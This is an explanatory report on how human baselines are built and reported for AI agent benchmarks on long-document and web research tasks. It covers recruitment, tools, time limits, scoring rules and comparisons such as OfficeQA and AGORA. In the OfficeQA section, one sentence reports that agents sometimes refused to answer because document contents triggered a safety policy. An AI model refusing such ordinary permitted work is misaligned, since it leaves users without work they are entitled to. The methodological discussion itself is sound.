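# Human baselines for AI agents on multi-step document tasks

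## What a human baseline is and why benchmarks report one

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a benchmark's tasks, under stated conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another. A human baseline lets them compare those systems with people as well. Benchmarks for long documents often report it as one row of the results table, labelled "human experts" or something similar. Whether that row separates systems that can do the job from systems that cannot depends on who the people were, what they had to work with and how the benchmark's makers marked their answers.

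Suppose an analyst has the annual reports of three companies and wants to know what share of their combined revenue went on advertising last year, with page references. The first company reports advertising of 42,000 and revenue of 600,000, in thousands of dollars. The second reports 58 and 1,400, in millions. The third gives revenue of $2.0 billion in its summary and advertising of $100 million in a note near the back. The analyst has to find all six figures, convert them to one unit, divide total advertising of $200 million by total revenue of $4,000 million, and write down 5% and the page numbers. This is an ordinary multi-step document task, and a mistake at any step makes the result wrong. *DocDancer* (Zhang, Lv et al., 2026) describes a smaller case from a real 73-page document. The correct answer is about 0.105, from dividing advertising expense of $714.3 million by revenue of $6,779.5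 million. One model used a marketing expense instead and returned 0.122, which looks just as plausible.

An agent is a language model that works through such a task in repeated steps, using tools such as search, a file reader or code. The harness is the software around the model that gives it those tools, its instructions and a budget of steps or time. The harness can change scores considerably. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to build working business agents, Claude Opus 5 scored from 44.7% to 59.1% depending on the harness and its settings. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, accepts this as a drawback of testing whole systems and compares it to crediting a person with more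 intelligence for having a calculator.

The gold answer is the answer the benchmark's makers treat as correct, which is 5% in the example. Single-run accuracy is the share of tasks a solver gets right with one attempt at each. The gap is the human score minus the agent's score on the same tasks, in percentage points. If the baseliners (the people whose attempts make up the baseline) solve 80 of 100 tasks and an agent solves 65, the gap is 15 points. The gap can be positive or negative, and both occurred across two document benchmarks, OfficeQA and AGORA.

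The gap between human and agent scores also depends on what each side receives. In a matched condition, people and agents get the same documents, search tool and instructions. In an oracle condition, the solver gets the exact pages needed, which separates search failures from reading failures. *MMLONGBENCH-DOC* (Ma, Zang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,082 questions on 135 long PDFs, tested three models in an oracle condition. Gemini-1.5-Pro gained more than 20 points when it had only the relevant pages but still reached only about 40%, so its failures came partly from poor search and partly from poor reading. *VistaTree* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found both problems in an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 43.5 when it had to choose its own pages and 61.0 when it was given the right ones, though the second test left out the unanswerable questions.

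### What the figure is for

The most basic use of a human baseline is to show that the tasks can be solved. If nobody can reach the gold answer from the documents, an agent's failure to reach it means nothing. Almost any success is enough for this purpose, provided the solver did not write the question. The solver can be a specialist with no time limit and several tries. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 466 questions for general assistants, many of which need web browsing or an attached file. *GAIA* had two new annotators answer each question independently and accepted the question when both agreed with its writer. This is good evidence that the questions can be solved, but weak evidence about how a typical office worker would do. A benchmark meant only to prove solvability would have no reason to recruit typical office workers.

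Having people answer the questions also exposes wrong or ambiguous gold answers. It helps to have several people answer each question independently and to have someone recheck the document when their answers differ. The average score is nearly useless for this. In GAIA, 68% of the questions were good as written, and the team corrected or removed the rest. This kind of checking does not catch everything. Ma and colleagues put their questions through three rounds of review, but two years later Zhang (2026) still changed 106 of the 1,082 annotations in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*. One gold answer gave the change in Amazon's return allowance as 60.3%, but the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, so the answer should have been −60.3%. Another counted 17 entries in a troubleshooting table that has 15, because some cells wrap onto a second line. Ten questions were about a document that the benchmark distributes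 under the wrong filename, so no solver could have answered them.

Errors like these do more harm as solvers improve, because a strong system loses points for reading the document correctly on questions a weak system would have got wrong anyway. Zhang observes that the resulting ceiling on scores looks, from outside, just like a limit on the models. In human scores, it would look like a limit on people. The error rate across the whole benchmark is unknown, since Zhang started with questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on.

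A baseline also helps readers judge whether a score is high or low for a given task. In *LongBench v2* (2024), a multiple-choice benchmark on long texts, human experts got 79% on questions about long dialogues, 55% on single documents and 36% on sets of documents. An agent scoring 50% on all three would be 29 points below the experts on dialogues but 14 points above them on sets of documents. This use has the strictest requirements. The baseline must be the average score of a named population on the same questions, under matched conditions and the same scoring rule. For general cognitive tests, Burnell and colleagues ask for a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A sample of working analysts would be more informative for the advertising question, but in both cases the population should be chosen first, because the score can't be interpreted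 without it.

Finally, a human baseline provides a reference for time and cost. People took about 6 minutes on GAIA's simplest questions and 17 on its hardest. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, that comes to between $3 and $8.50 a question. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs agents on common benchmarks and records what they cost, spent $665.89 on a Claude Opus 4 agent for 165 GAIA questions, or about $4 each. A Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent did almost as well for 74 cents each. Reliable estimates of human cost require timing people who do this work for a living, with their usual tools, and recording how often they are right. In *LongBench v2*, experts spent a median of 6.1 minutes on multi-document questions, less than the 8.9 minutes they spent on single-document ones, but they got barely a third of the multi-document questions right. They could also answer "I don't know"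 after 15 minutes, so the recorded times understate how long the hardest questions take.

### Four figures with one name

Papers use "human performance" to mean at least four different measurements. One is the score of the question writers' own answers. These usually become the gold answers, so they score 100% by definition and don't show how hard the questions are. Writers also work in the opposite order from solvers, finding the evidence first and then writing a question about it.

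Agreement between annotators differs from a human baseline. It measures how consistently people judge, and two people can agree on a wrong answer. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance level. When Ma and colleagues had annotators check one another's work, kappa was 0.42 and verdicts were inconsistent on 17.5% of the samples. Kappa can be this low even when most verdicts match, because people who approve most of what they see will often agree by chance. Neither number measures the share of questions a person would answer correctly.

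The average performance of recruited people is what most readers have in mind, and it fits the definition of a human baseline most directly. It describes what to expect from one member of the group on one attempt. The best expert attempt describes the top of the group and can be far above the average. It is also unstable, because it depends on a single person and tends to rise as the group grows. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample maximum because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

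A baseline's label does not always show which kind it is. The "Human Experts" row in Ma and colleagues' results comes from their own annotators, ten of the paper's authors who all held a doctorate or were studying for one. They were expert readers but not experts in every field the documents covered, which ranged from financial filings to dishwasher manuals. As annotators, they also already knew what kinds of questions the benchmark contains.

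### Two older gaps and what became of them

GAIA and MMLongBench-Doc are old by the field's standards, but their human figures are still cited. When GAIA appeared in November 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. Mialon and colleagues interpreted the gap as a sign that models lacked robustness, since they did well on law and medical exams but failed at tasks that are conceptually simple, though tedious, for people. The paper even tied the arrival of artificial general intelligence to matching the average person on such questions.

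The 92% is the annotators' estimated success rate while they were validating the questions. Validation also involved repairing or dropping questions on which they disagreed, so some of the high score probably comes from this selection. GPT-4 had an advantage too, because the researchers picked its plugins by hand to suit each question.

By October 2025, the best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* was 64.8% on the 165 public validation questions. People scored 92%, about 27 points higher, but on the full set of questions. The models behind the 64.8% are now more than a year old, so that result doesn't show whether an agent has since passed 92%. If an agent does so on the public questions, someone would need to check that it didn't find the published answers while browsing the web.

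On MMLongBench-Doc in 2024, people scored 65.8% and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 42.8%. Ma and colleagues took the 23-point gap as proof that the task was far from solved and the benchmark was worth having. In late 2025, *DocLens*, a Google system that splits the work among several agents, reported "surpassing human experts", and other systems later made similar claims. The scores below are all percentages on this benchmark.

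| Solver | Reported accuracy | Score from an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| People (2024) | 65.8 | none |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 42.8 | none |
| Zhang and colleagues, with GPT-5.2 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
| *DocSkill* (2026), with Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.2 | 68.9 |

The DocDancer row shows how much a result can depend on the scoring method. The benchmark's official method extracts a short answer from the response and compares it with the gold answer by fixed rules. Under those rules, the agent scores nearly nine points below people. With a language model as judge, it scores almost two points above them, but the judge did not score the human answers in that comparison. The system's claim to exceed human level has better support on another benchmark, DocBench, where it scored 85.5 against 81.2. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (Ak, Mohta and colleagues, 2026) used the official scorer and reports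 62.5% for its best agent, still below the human figure. It also rescored the closest earlier system with the official scorer, and the result was about nine points lower than the one from a judge. The best of the 19 models on the official *MMLongBench-Doc Leaderboard* scores 61.9%.

The highest score so far is 72.8%, from *DocPilot* (2026) with Gemini-2.5-Pro. It appears in the same column as the human score of 65.8%, but that column probably mixes two scoring methods, because it also includes a 67.6% for DocLens that Zhang and colleagues list as a judge's score. The judge may well be more accurate than the official method. *DocScope* (2026), another document benchmark, tested the official method against human marking and measured its accuracy at 0.800, lower than that of a judge-based method. Even so, a fair comparison requires scoring human and agent answers by the same method.

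DocSkill is the strongest case of an agent scoring above the human baseline, since it lists accuracy and the judge's score separately and both exceed 65.8%. But its lead of 3.4 points is smaller than the uncertainty in the human score. People answered only 238 questions, from 29 of the 135 documents. If those questions were independent, the standard error would be √(0.658 × 0.342 / 238), or about 3.1 points, and the 95% range would be roughly 60% to 72%. The true range is wider because questions about the same document are not independent. The agents answered the whole set, sometimes in a different edition. Cheng and colleagues, for example, print the 2024 human score beside results on a version with 1,091 questions. Correcting the gold answers would change everyone's score by an unknown amount, and Zhang warns against comparing results on the revised set with those on the original.

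Agents now correctly answer short factual questions about long PDFs about as often as a small group of careful academics did, so the 23-point deficit measured in 2024 is gone or nearly gone. Although agents' scores have passed the human baseline, this does not show that they beat those academics on the same questions, let alone that they read documents as well as people in general. The DocSkill configuration that scored 69.2% on this benchmark scored 41.0% on MMHop-DocBench, a newer multilingual benchmark whose questions chain several pieces of evidence together. Human experts scored 61.7% on a sample of those questions.

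## How the human test is set up

Before testing people, a benchmark's makers decide whom to recruit, how to train them, which questions and tools to give them, how long to allow and how to mark the answers. Each decision can raise or lower the human score, sometimes by more than the gap between people and agents.

### Recruiting and training people

The broadest option is the representative sample of educated adults that Burnell and colleagues propose for general cognitive tests. It would let them report what percentage of people an AI system outperforms. On the advertising question, though, such a sample would include many people who have never opened an annual report, which would lower the average. Burnell and colleagues also warn that cognitive tests can't replace tests on the work a system will do.

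Trained annotators are a narrower group, easier to hire in numbers and used to following detailed instructions. *VeriWeb* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 302 long web research tasks, used annotators with at least a bachelor's degree, hired through a data annotation company. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft test on Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, used people who are as skilled with those programs as a working professional but have no special knowledge of the documents' subjects. Even careful annotators like these may lose points when a question depends on knowledge of the field, such as the difference between advertising expense and marketing expense.

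Working professionals should lose fewer of those points, but they cost more, and scores within a small group can vary widely. Srivastava and colleagues had two applied scientists attempt each of the seven tasks in AppSci-Bench, which involve building a working AI agent for a business. On a task about turning recorded customer calls into structured records, one person scored about 45% and the other 74%. Across the seven tasks, the two scores differed by 17 points on average. With so few people, replacing one of them could easily move the human average by five or ten points.

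Readers therefore need to know who took part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI developers should report about such tests. The standard covers evaluations of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but its rules on human baselines fit document work just as well. At a minimum, a developer must report the number of participants and their qualifications. For full credit, it must also explain how it recruited them and disclose likely sources of bias, such as drawing every expert from one research group.

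Baseliners need to learn what counts as a complete answer, including which unit to use, how far to round, whether to cite a page, and what to write when the documents don't contain the answer. People who don't know these conventions lose points even when they understand the document. Burnell and colleagues ask that people get the same instructions, response format and worked examples as the AI system.

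AppSci-Bench also let people check that what they had built would connect to the test environment. A connection fault can make otherwise good work fail. Of 287 attempts by AI models to build an agent, 87 failed mainly because of interface or execution errors. People can also be trained too much. After long practice on questions from the same template, they learn where the answers usually are, and their scores then overstate how well they would do on an unfamiliar document.

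### Choosing questions they have not seen

Baseliners should not have written, reviewed or already answered the questions. AppSci-Bench excluded task authors and barred participants from its code repository. VeriWeb brought in new people for its timed human test. The annotators who had supplied its gold answers would have been a poor choice because they were allowed to reword the intermediate steps of each task. Someone who has done that has an advantage on the test, because they know which sources contain the answer and how the task's makers interpreted ambiguous phrases.

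People are slower and more expensive than agents, so they often answer only a sample of the tasks, and the choice of sample affects their average score. VeriWeb took ten tasks from each of five difficulty levels, which shows how scores change as tasks get harder. But the plain average over those 50 tasks doesn't estimate performance on all 302, because the five levels are not equally common in the benchmark. Drawing a random sample or weighting each level by its share of the benchmark avoids this problem. In either case, the agents' scores should come from the same tasks as the human scores.

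### Documents, tools and reading conditions

To match test conditions, some teams have built one search interface for both people and agents, as the PDF benchmark MADQA did. People and agents may not receive the same information even when their files are identical.

One of the two parts of the Office Comprehension Benchmark has 902 questions about the contents of 240 files, such as a value in a table, a label on a chart or a comment in the margin. Shaik and colleagues broke each reference answer into separate claims and measured the share of claims that a response got right. Only one annotator answered each question. In what the team calls a single-pass setup, that person received the file and the question and wrote one free-form answer. The models likewise received the file and the question once, through their public chat websites.

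| File type | People | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 78.6% | 91.5% | 68.7% | 55.3% |
| PowerPoint | 68.3% | 86.6% | 85.9% | 64.9% |
| Excel | 45.9% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 61.0% |

The best model beat people on all three file types, by 13 points on Word, 18 on PowerPoint and 27 on Excel. Shaik and colleagues write that all three models beat people on every file type, but their figures support this only for Excel. On Word, people outscored both GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

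The human test covered only 76% of the Excel questions, because the team added the rest later. Even if people had earned full marks on all the added questions, their Excel score would have risen only to about 59%, still below all three models.

The reading conditions are a better explanation. Many Excel questions require tracing a formula, adding up figures across sheets or calculating a total for a filtered range. A person reading once can overlook a cell, while a model can scan the whole sheet systematically. Shaik and colleagues expect people with relevant expertise to do better on these questions. A second look would probably help too, as would a check by a colleague, which is common in offices when a number matters. The 45.9% is therefore a fair estimate for one competent office worker answering quickly and alone, but a poor one for an accounting team.

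The models also had handicaps. GPT-5.5 scored 6% on questions about hyperlinks in Word files and 17% on questions about headers. Gemini scored zero on Word footers and on PowerPoint speaker notes. Anyone who opens the file in the right program can easily see these items, but the models probably never received them because the chat website dropped them when it converted the file. The results are a fair test of the product a customer would use, but weaker evidence of the model's ability to read.

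The benchmark's other part has 120 harder questions that call for professional analysis, and the best of the three models scored 59.3% on it. Shaik and colleagues call the models "sub-expert" on this work, but they didn't test any experts. Experts wrote the reference answers, and the comparison assumes that other experts would match them.

Restrictions on tools can also lower the human score. The annotators who recorded VeriWeb's gold answers could not use AI or Ctrl+F search, and they could type only google.com into the browser's address bar. These rules helped produce clean recordings for training and evaluating agents. In a timed test, a ban on Ctrl+F would lower people's scores for a reason unrelated to how well they read.

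### Whether people may use AI

The usual argument for banning baseliners from using AI is that a baseline should measure people. If a baseliner pastes the question into a chatbot, the human score partly measures the chatbot, and the gap between people and agents shrinks or becomes meaningless. The argument for allowing AI is that many professionals now work with it, so a baseline without it measures a way of working that is disappearing. A ban is also hard to enforce when baseliners work remotely.

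AppSci-Bench let participants use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with the Claude Opus 4.8 model. They had a soft limit of four hours, could question a simulated business client as often as they liked, and submitted their work to the same evaluation as the agents. Srivastava and colleagues then compared their scores with those of Opus 4.8 working alone. Participants averaged 58% across the seven tasks, and the agent averaged 54%. Participants had their largest lead on checking supplier invoices, where both participants scored 99% and the agent averaged 72%. The agent led by 70% to 54% on making slide decks.

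Since the same model was available on both sides, the four-point difference comes closer to measuring what a person adds to Opus 4.8 than how people compare with AI. People may have helped mainly by asking better questions. They drew out 83% of the requirements the simulated client held back, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 alone. They went back to the client throughout the work, typically more than 20 times, while the agent tended to ask its questions first and then build.

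Even this comparison is difficult to interpret, because people had Claude Code while the agent they were compared with ran in the researchers' own harness. On reviewing documents for policy violations, people averaged 54% and the agent 35%. Opus 4.8 running alone in Claude Code reached 53% on that task, even though its score counted only the lowest of three separate attempts at each test case. Most of the apparent human advantage on that task could therefore have come from the better harness.

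A cleaner design would test people without AI, people with it, and the same model alone in the same harness. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the assistant helps, and comparing the last two would show how much the person adds. This design needs at least twice as many participants as one with a single human group, since nobody should attempt the same task twice. A benchmark that can include only one human group should choose it according to the benchmark's purpose. People without AI are a stable reference point for comparing models over several years. People with AI are the better comparison for a company deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, but the result goes out of date with every new assistant.

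### Time and pay

VeriWeb is the clearest example of how much a human score can depend on time. Its tasks require finding several linked facts. One requires identifying the earliest known warship to sink on its maiden voyage, then finding the year of its recovery, its location, the museum that displays it and the name of an anchor-related artifact there. Thirty annotators produced the gold answers, spending one to two hours on each task. Two independent teams reviewed every submission and returned any with problems. Another reviewer made the final check.

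Liu and colleagues expect human performance to be "very close to 100%" because human experts wrote all the answers. This estimate covers only the people who wrote the questions. The process shows that one person, with ample time and several rounds of correction, can produce an answer that reviewers accept. It doesn't show whether a second person starting from nothing would reach the same answer.

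A careful newcomer would lose credit wherever a mistake in the gold answers affected the final answer, and reviewers can miss such mistakes. In the warship task, the gold answer to one intermediate step gives 1906 as the year the *Lusitania* sank. The ship was new in 1906 and sank in 1915. All the reviewers missed this mistake, though it doesn't change the final answer, which is the *Vasa*.

Liu and colleagues also ran a real test, with a limit of 12 minutes per task because the AI agents that search and browse the web usually took about that long. Five new annotators, again with at least a bachelor's degree, worked on the sample of 50 tasks and didn't fully solve any of them.

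The table below compares people with the four "deep research" agents, commercial systems from Google and OpenAI that search the web and write up what they find. The columns are the five difficulty levels, which come from how well AI agents had done on each task, not from human judgement. The figures are completion rates, meaning the share of requested items that an answer gets right according to an AI judge, so a person can score 47% without finishing a single task.

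| Level | How AI agents had done on these tasks | People, 12 minutes | Deep research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least one full success | 47% | 63–93% |
| 2 | No full success, more than 15% complete on average | 40% | 34–63% |
| 3 | No full success, 5–15% complete | 15% | 8–24% |
| 4 | No full success, up to 5% complete | 6% | 1–7% |
| 5 | No progress at all | 1% | 0% |

Averaged equally across the five levels, people scored about 22% and the deep research agents scored between 23% and 33%. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents can surpass people who are short of time. The evidence for this is strong only at Level 1, where all four agents were well ahead. Level 1 also favours agents by design, because it includes only tasks that some agent had already solved. At the other levels, which had just ten tasks each, people scored within the agents' range or one point above it. People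 did not solve any task completely, but this counts less against them because no agent had solved the 40 tasks from Levels 2 to 5 either. All of these agents date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

The time limit surely explains some of the drop from 100% to 22%. The average recorded demonstration contains 272.5 actions, such as clicks and scrolls, and reproducing one in 12 minutes would require an action every 2.6 seconds. But the two figures differ in other ways too. Nobody measured the 100%, and the five new people had no reviewers to send their work back and no chance to reword the steps.

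People's scores also fell from level to level in the same order as the agents', although the levels were set without using human results. Tasks with more to find may be harder for everyone, or some upper-level tasks may have wrong or ambiguous gold answers that no solver could match. Giving the same 50 tasks to new people for two hours each would help to tell these explanations apart. If their scores rose close to 100%, the time limit would be the main cause of the drop. If they stayed low at Levels 4 and 5, the gold answers would need checking.

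A human baseline measures speed if the time limit is too short and persistence if there is no limit. Either is acceptable if readers know which one was measured. McCaslin and colleagues therefore require a developer that reports a human baseline to state, at minimum, how much time participants had and what resources they could use, such as internet access or specialist software. For full credit, the developer must also describe how it motivated participants and how long they actually spent on a typical question.

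Under that rule, VeriWeb's 12-minute limit counts as properly reported, but it is unclear whether the five new annotators could use Ctrl+F. The appendix on the Office Comprehension Benchmark's human test gives neither the time allowed nor the time spent. This is a serious omission because the paper attributes the low Excel score partly to people missing things in a single pass, and a single pass through a large workbook could take two minutes or 20.

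How people are paid affects how hard they try, and therefore their scores. A flat fee per answer encourages them to finish quickly and accept the first plausible number, while a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to check it. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good practice with an invented example in which experts earn an hourly rate plus a bonus that grows with their score. They warn that a poorly motivated group produces an artificially low baseline, which makes the AI look more capable than it is.

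Low pay probably doesn't explain VeriWeb's timed result. The five annotators earned $20 per task, or at least $100 an hour, while the people who wrote the gold answers earned $50 for one to two hours' work. However, the $20 fee didn't depend on accuracy.

### Hiding the answers, keeping logs and marking

Baseliners must not see the gold answers before they finish, and it is safer not to tell them how they are doing along the way. People who get feedback after each question learn the test makers' conventions, such as whether "revenue" includes interest income, and score higher on later questions. This gives them an advantage over an agent that starts every question afresh.

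Keeping the answers secret is harder when the test involves the open web. VeriWeb's dataset is public, so a person or an agent searching for an unusual phrase from a question could find the benchmark itself. To protect its answers, AppSci-Bench ran agents in an isolated environment and scanned for leaks. The scan raised 348 alerts, all of which were false alarms according to a human check. AppSci-Bench prohibited human participants from opening the repository, which relied more on trust.

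Researchers can use logs of what people did to check such rules and explain the scores. A screen recording can show whether a person misread the right document or never found it. AppSci-Bench's figure of 83% for requirements comes from 13 transcripts of people's conversations with the simulated client. A 14th transcript was corrupted and left out.

VeriWeb told annotators to find the answers first, then start the recorder and go through the search again. The demonstrations include every click and keystroke, but the 272.5 actions come from this repeated search, which probably left out wrong turns made in the original. Anyone using these logs to estimate how much work a task takes would therefore probably get too low a figure.

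The last step is to mark people's answers by the same rule as the agents', which removes one obvious source of unfairness. Shaik and colleagues did this, but their rule can still favor models. Their Excel questions have 1.8 separate claims each on average, and a response earns credit only for the claims it states. Models tend to write long answers that mention everything. A person who writes down just the number may lose credit for a supporting detail that seemed too obvious to include. Clear instructions about how much to write would reduce this effect.

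Automated judges may also treat human answers differently from agent answers, and developers rarely check for this. VeriWeb compared its AI judge with human markers on 50 answers and found close agreement on very good and very bad ones. The judge was stricter on middling answers: the human markers placed 70% of those it scored from 4 up to 6 out of 10 in the next band up. People produce this kind of partly correct answer when they run out of time. However, all 50 answers came from an AI agent, so the comparison did not directly test how the judge handles human writing.

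Good work can also fail under strict rules for full success. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which an agent researches a topic on the web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. A typical task has about 25 checks, and the agent must pass all of them for a full success. The best agent did so on 2.7% of the tasks.

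If the automated marker wrongly rejected 3% of correct items, independently of one another, a person whose work was flawless would pass all 25 checks only about 47% of the time (0.97²⁵). The marker's real error rate on flawless work is unknown, but an expert who reviewed 100 of its decisions on agents' work agreed with only 82. Without a human score under the same rule, it is hard to tell how much of the agents' near-total failure is due to the marking rather than the agents.

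### Why many benchmarks skip it

KNOWS has no controlled human baseline, which Gill and colleagues attribute to cost. They estimated that each of the 110 tasks would take three hours. At $15 an hour, one person per task would cost $4,950, before any recruitment platform fees.

The three-hour figure is a rough estimate based on the edit histories of the model answers the team made while building the benchmark. Google's system logged edits about every three minutes, and the researchers treated any break longer than an hour as the end of a session. This method leaves out time spent reading before the first edit and counts breaks of up to an hour, such as lunch, as work. The people editing also knew the tasks well, so a newcomer might need longer.

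Nearly $5,000 is a lot for some university groups, but it is small compared with the rest of the project. Gill and colleagues report that each task took 9 to 18 hours of expert work to build, or between 990 and 1,980 hours in all. A baseline with one person per task would have taken another 330 hours. Like the Office Comprehension Benchmark's baseline, it couldn't have shown how much people differ, because it would have had only one attempt per task. Three people per task would cost $14,850 at the same wage, or $59,400 if the benchmark needed professionals at $60 an hour.

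Besides being expensive, human tests are hard to keep current and to repeat. Benchmarks keep changing after the human test, as with the missing Excel questions, and each new or corrected question makes the human score a little less comparable. Web pages change too, so people who take the test in spring may see different evidence from agents that take it in autumn. After fixing a fault in the instructions, a team can rerun an agent overnight but can't retest people who have already seen the questions.

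Someone on the KNOWS team completed every task, and the results passed all the automated checks, so the tasks are possible. But the team also debugged the checks against those same results until they passed, so the 100% score doesn't show how well a newcomer would do.

McCaslin and colleagues accept that a baseline may sometimes be impractical or uninformative. They ask developers who leave one out to explain why and to give readers some other point of comparison. Gill and colleagues explain why they left one out and show the calculation behind their reason, which is more useful than just stating that people would do well.

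A smaller test would have been affordable. Having three newcomers attempt each of 20 randomly chosen KNOWS tasks would take 180 hours and cost $2,700 at $15 an hour. If people fully succeeded about half the time, the margin of error with 20 tasks would be at most about 22 percentage points either way. That is too wide to rank two good agents against people, but a test of this size could easily distinguish a human success rate of 50% from an agent's 3%.

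## Why two document benchmarks found opposite gaps

Two studies from 2026 gave people small tests, one with 30 questions and the other with 40. Both tests involved finding figures in a large archive and calculating answers from them. Agents beat people by 15 points on OfficeQA, but people beat the best agent by more than 22 points on AGORA.

### Thirty questions on Treasury bulletins

OfficeQA comes from Databricks, a data and AI software company. The benchmark's archive is the *Treasury Bulletin*, a US government periodical that came out monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that. Its roughly 89,000 pages are full of nested tables and footnotes, and the Treasury often revised figures in later issues. An easy question requires finding total spending on national defense in the calendar year 1940 by adding up the monthly figures in one table. A harder one requires calculating the slope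 and intercept of a straight line fitted to income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942. OfficeQA Full has 246 questions, and OfficeQA Pro contains the 133 harder ones.

*OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) tested three people on 30 questions drawn at random from the Full set. All three had helped create the benchmark, but none answered a question they had written or reviewed. They first worked with the whole archive on FRASER, a website of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, where they could browse issues by decade and search for keywords. Later they answered the same questions in an oracle condition, which gave them the exact PDF pages. They had the same instructions as the agents, including reminders to keep full precision and use the latest revised figures. They also knew the researchers were timing them.

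The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each in its maker's harness. The table shows the averages for the three people and the three agents. "Parsed text" means Databricks' software had already converted the PDFs into text and tables.

| Solver | Whole archive | Minutes per question | Exact pages supplied | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, PDFs | 34.6% | 31.4 | 51.1% | 19.2 |
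| Agents, PDFs | 50.0% | 15.4 | 71.1% | 5.3 |
| Agents, parsed text | 56.7% | 3.5 | 72.2% | 2.1 |

With PDFs on both sides, the gap was −15.4 points when everyone had to search and −20.0 points when nobody did.

The human oracle score is hard to interpret because people answered from the exact pages only after they had already spent about half an hour on each question. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues chose this order so that nobody would see the right pages before having to look for them, and the reverse order would have been worse. But people's 16.5-point improvement combines the benefits of having the pages and of making a second attempt. The agents started each question afresh, so their 21.1-point improvement with PDFs is a cleaner measure of how many points they lose by having to search. If the first attempt helped people, newcomers given the exact pages would have scored below 51.1%, and the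 agents' lead would have been wider. The study could have avoided this problem by having one person search for the answer to a given question and a different person answer it from the exact pages.

Even with the right pages, people most often failed by taking a similar but wrong figure. One used the total for "Public Debt Securities" when the question asked about "Total interest-bearing Public Debt". Others ignored the requested format. One answered 19.519 trillion when the question asked for millions (the gold answer was 19,519,306), and some gave a percentage instead of a decimal. People also mistyped numbers, such as entering 0.8525 for 0.88525. Agents never made typing errors, since they pass numbers from one step to the next in code.

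The agents' characteristic errors came from reading the PDFs. Issues from before 1996 are scans of paper, and the team had removed the text layer from many of the files because it was inaccurate. The agents therefore used optical character recognition (OCR) software to turn the page images into text, and none tried to read the pages with the model's own vision. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA*, the benchmark's first announcement, describes an agent reading 508 as 608, and columns that shifted during conversion, putting numbers under the wrong headings. For agents working from the original PDFs, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues put the failure rate from such errors at 40–50%. Agents also occasionally refused to answer because a document's contents triggered a safety policy. People finished well behind the agents even though they had neither problem.

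### Forty questions from eight fields

*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,664 real documents from eight fields, including law, health, finance and agriculture. Each of its 362 questions comes with the documents for its field, and the answer is a single number in a set format. To answer one question, the solver must divide the largest yearly growth rate in a Japanese housing survey by the yearly change in average home values in England. The question describes both sources without giving their titles, so the solver has to work out which reports to open.

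Graduate researchers answered 40 questions, five from each field, and got 33 right, or 82.5%. The best of eight models, Gemini-3.1-Pro, got 24 right, or 60.0%, and GPT-5.5 got 22. Each question seems to have had just one human answer, compared with three in OfficeQA, because the human scores by field are all multiples of 20%.

The annotators and agents worked under more similar conditions than in OfficeQA. The annotators worked in a text editor on the same files as the agents and used the same search program, though the agents could also run code. No annotator answered a question they had helped create, and the gold answers stayed hidden until the end. The annotators then worked through the reference solutions and confirmed all 40 gold answers, including those for the seven questions they had missed.

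Guo and colleagues drew the questions at random but required each model's score on the sample to be close to its score on the whole benchmark. The agents' results are therefore typical of their performance. Guo's team could not check this for people, who may have found the sample easier or harder than the whole benchmark. Both studies have wide margins of error because their samples had 30 and 40 questions.

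### The difference is mostly between the people

Agents did about equally well in the two studies. The three agents on OfficeQA averaged 50.0% with PDFs, and AGORA's three best models averaged 55.0%. People scored 34.6% on one benchmark and 82.5% on the other, a difference of 48 points. Any explanation of the opposite gaps must mainly account for this difference in human scores.

The teams' choice of agents doesn't explain the opposite gaps. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compared people with the average of three agents, and Guo and colleagues with the best of eight models. Using the average of AGORA's top three instead would widen people's lead to 27.5 points.

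Familiarity with the documents doesn't explain the opposite gaps either. OfficeQA's annotators had already written questions about the bulletins, but they still got only about a third of the answers right. AGORA's annotators were not certified professionals in the fields they were reading about. Some had helped create other questions in the benchmark, but that would make them at most as familiar with their documents as OfficeQA's annotators were. Financial material also doesn't seem to be too hard for people in general, since AGORA's annotators got all five of their finance questions right.

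Search tools explain at most part of the difference. FRASER's search was basic, while AGORA gave people only one field's documents to search. On a subset of 104 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 54.8% with one field's documents and 38.5% when Guo and colleagues pooled all the files in a single folder. People might well have lost points with the pooled files too. But even when OfficeQA's annotators didn't have to search, they scored 31 points below AGORA's annotators, who did.

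Document format should have favored people in OfficeQA, because they could read scanned pages directly while agents depended on conversion software. With parsed text, the agents' lead over people in the full-archive test grew from 15 points to 22. In AGORA, people and agents read identical text files, and no question depended on the 4% of PDF pages that failed to convert. That removed the agents' main handicap, so they should have done better against people on AGORA than on OfficeQA, but they did worse.

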